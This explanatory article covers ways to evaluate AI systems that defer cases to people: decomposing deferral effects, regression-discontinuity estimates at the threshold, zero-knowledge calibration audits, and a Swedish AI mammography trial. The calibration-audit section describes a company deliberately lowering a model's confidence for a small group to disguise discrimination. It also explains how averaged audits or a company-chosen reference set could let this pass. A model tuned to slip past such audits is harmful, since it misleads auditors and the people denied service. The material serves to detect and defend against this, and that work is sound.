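For the rare scans, the effect of deferring is 90% − 60% = 30 points with the good doctors and 55% − 60% = −5 points with the weak ones. A negative effect means that the deferred cases did worse, on average, than they would have with the model, which is the second condition for a hidden case. With 100 deferred scans, the margin of error is about 11 points for the good doctors and 14 for the weak ones, if the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. That is enough scans to detect the 30-point benefit, but detecting the 5-point harm would take about 750.

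Most studies instead report how much the whole system improves on the model alone. Palomba and colleagues show that this figure equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share deferred. With the good doctors, a 30-point gain on a tenth of the scans becomes a three-point gain overall. A reader who knows the share deferred and the overall accuracy of both the system and the model can therefore calculate the effect on deferred cases without seeing any individual answers.

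Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. On a set of posts that might contain hate speech, deferring everything to people raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. When the best method deferred about a tenth of the posts, accuracy on those rose by 29.5 points, so the method was good at finding the posts that people judged better than the model did. On photographs of galaxies, deferring more than 30% of the images lowered accuracy on the deferred ones, because individual annotators did worse than the model.

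The chest X-ray results from Palomba and colleagues show why the effect of deferral needs to be broken down by group. The task was to detect airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. At 80% coverage, deferring to a radiologist raised accuracy on the deferred X-rays by 21 points overall and by 26 points for men. The gain for women was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. If about half the deferred X-rays were of women, the overall figure implies a gain of roughly 15 points for them. With only about 180 deferred X-rays at this coverage, a gain of that size could easily fail to reach significance. An evaluator who suspects that deferral helps one sex more should test the difference between the effects for men and women, which requires a larger sample.

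### Comparing cases at the threshold

In the second situation, the evaluator has the model's answers only on the cases it kept and people's decisions only on the cases it deferred. A company might refuse to give an auditor the model's answers on the deferred cases. This also happens when a hospital introduces a model into work that doctors used to do alone, because no doctor then reads the scans the model keeps.

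Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Suppose the system gives each case a score $k$ and defers it when the score is at least $\kappa$. Cases just above and just below $\kappa$ should be nearly alike, except that people decide the first and the model decides the second. If $T$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the effect at the threshold is

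$$\tau_{\text{RD}} = \lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid k] \;-\; \lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid k]$$

For example, doctors might be right on 91% of 200 scans just above the threshold, and the model on 85% of 200 just below it. The estimated effect of deferral is six points, but the margin of error is also about six points, so even 400 borderline scans are barely enough to tell whether deferral helped. On the real datasets, most of the estimates at the threshold were also inconclusive.

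The estimate is useful for setting the threshold. A positive effect suggests deferring slightly more cases, and a negative effect suggests deferring fewer. In the synthetic data, the effect was −36 points at 20% coverage and +49 points at 60%, and the system was most accurate between 40% and 50%. But the estimate applies only to borderline cases. In the scan example, every confidence score was either 0.96 or 0.60, so a threshold of 0.8 would leave no borderline scans to compare, and the method couldn't detect that weak doctors were misreading the rare ones.

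The comparison also assumes that accuracy would change smoothly around the threshold if the same person or model decided every case. But people may try harder when they know that a model has deferred to them, as participants in the wildlife experiment may have done, and the jump in accuracy at the threshold would then partly reflect that extra effort.

An evaluator can't prove this assumption but can look for signs that it is wrong. One test checks whether scores bunch up on one side of the threshold, which could mean that someone is manipulating them. Another checks whether patients on the two sides are similar in age and other characteristics that deferral can't have changed. A third checks for jumps at false thresholds, where there should be none. The galaxy data failed the first and third tests. Most of the scores lay close to one value, and Palomba and colleagues advise caution about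 those results.

### Checking whether the doubt is real

The checks so far rely on the model's uncertainty being real. But an institution could deliberately make a model look unsure about people it would rather not serve, to disguise discrimination as caution. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) proposes an audit to detect this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy.

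The auditor collects cases with known answers, sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. If the model is right on 92% of the cases where its confidence is about 60%, its confidence is much too low.

An average over all confidence bins can miss the problem when the affected group is small. In a test on loan data, Rabanser and colleagues lowered the model's confidence for about 2% of applicants. Accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, still within the one to three points they suggest an auditor might tolerate in a model that hasn't been tampered with. But at the affected confidence level, the gap was 11 points. Their audit therefore tests every bin separately.

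A company may not want to show its model to an auditor, and an auditor can't simply trust the confidence scores that the company reports. *Confidential Guardian* solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret information without revealing anything else about it. The audit has four steps:

1. The company commits to a model cryptographically, so it can't swap in another one during the audit.
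2. It proves that each confidence score on the reference set came from that model.
3. It proves that it put each case in the right bin and added up the results correctly.
4. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every bin is below a limit set in advance.

The time and communication the proof requires depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about an hour for the 9,000 reference cases. For a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, the researchers put the figures at 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. At that rate, the 4,741 reference images would require 18 days and six terabytes of communication.

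The audit works only if the reference set includes the affected group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of that group's cases from the set, the gap shrank and detection became unreliable. With none left, the model still looked slightly underconfident, probably because its confidence had also fallen on similar cases outside the group. A company that supplies its own reference set could leave out the groups it targets, so an auditor who chooses the set instead has to anticipate which groups those might be. If a lender has always turned a group away, the auditor would also have to find repayment records from another lender or ask the lender to approve some applicants at random.

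A model can fail the test because it is badly calibrated by accident, so a failure doesn't prove bad intent. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate. Declined cases may also fare badly under a policy that passes. If a lender has little data on a group, its model's uncertainty about the members may be genuine, and the lender could decline all of them and still pass the audit. Opposite errors in two groups can also cancel within a bin, so auditors should repeat the test within each group they can identify.

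### Trials that count everyone

A randomised trial can detect harm without access to a model's hidden answers or confidence scores, because it compares everyone's outcomes with and without the system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast cancer screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The analysis excluded only 19 women.

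The AI system did not decide any cases alone. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also helped the radiologists detect possible cancers. An early analysis found that using the system in this way reduced their reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

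The danger was that women with lower scores would lose the second reader who might have found their cancer. A count of cancers found at screening would leave out the cancers missed this way. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or, after a woman's last scheduled screening, within two years. If the AI system had given low scores to a type of cancer that single readers tend to miss, many of those cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers and counted against the system, even if no one had thought to record that type.

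| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, despite the news headlines. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. The share of cancers found at screening was higher with AI, and the difference was statistically significant. This increase was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, and it held for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones.

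For the women whose scans got less human attention, the trial provides much better evidence than any score computed on the AI system's own predictions. But it tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of using one reader from the effect of the detection support. Single reading might have missed some cancers while the support helped radiologists find others.

Even a trial this large can miss harm to a small group. The two rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If a group made up 5% of the women and had average risk, it would have only about five interval cancers under standard screening. A doubling under AI-supported screening would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

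Trials also take time. This one began enrolling women in April 2021, and its full results came out in January 2026. A hospital that has since replaced the AI system would need other evidence, such as continued monitoring of interval cancers, to show that the new version doesn't miss cancers the tested one would have flagged.
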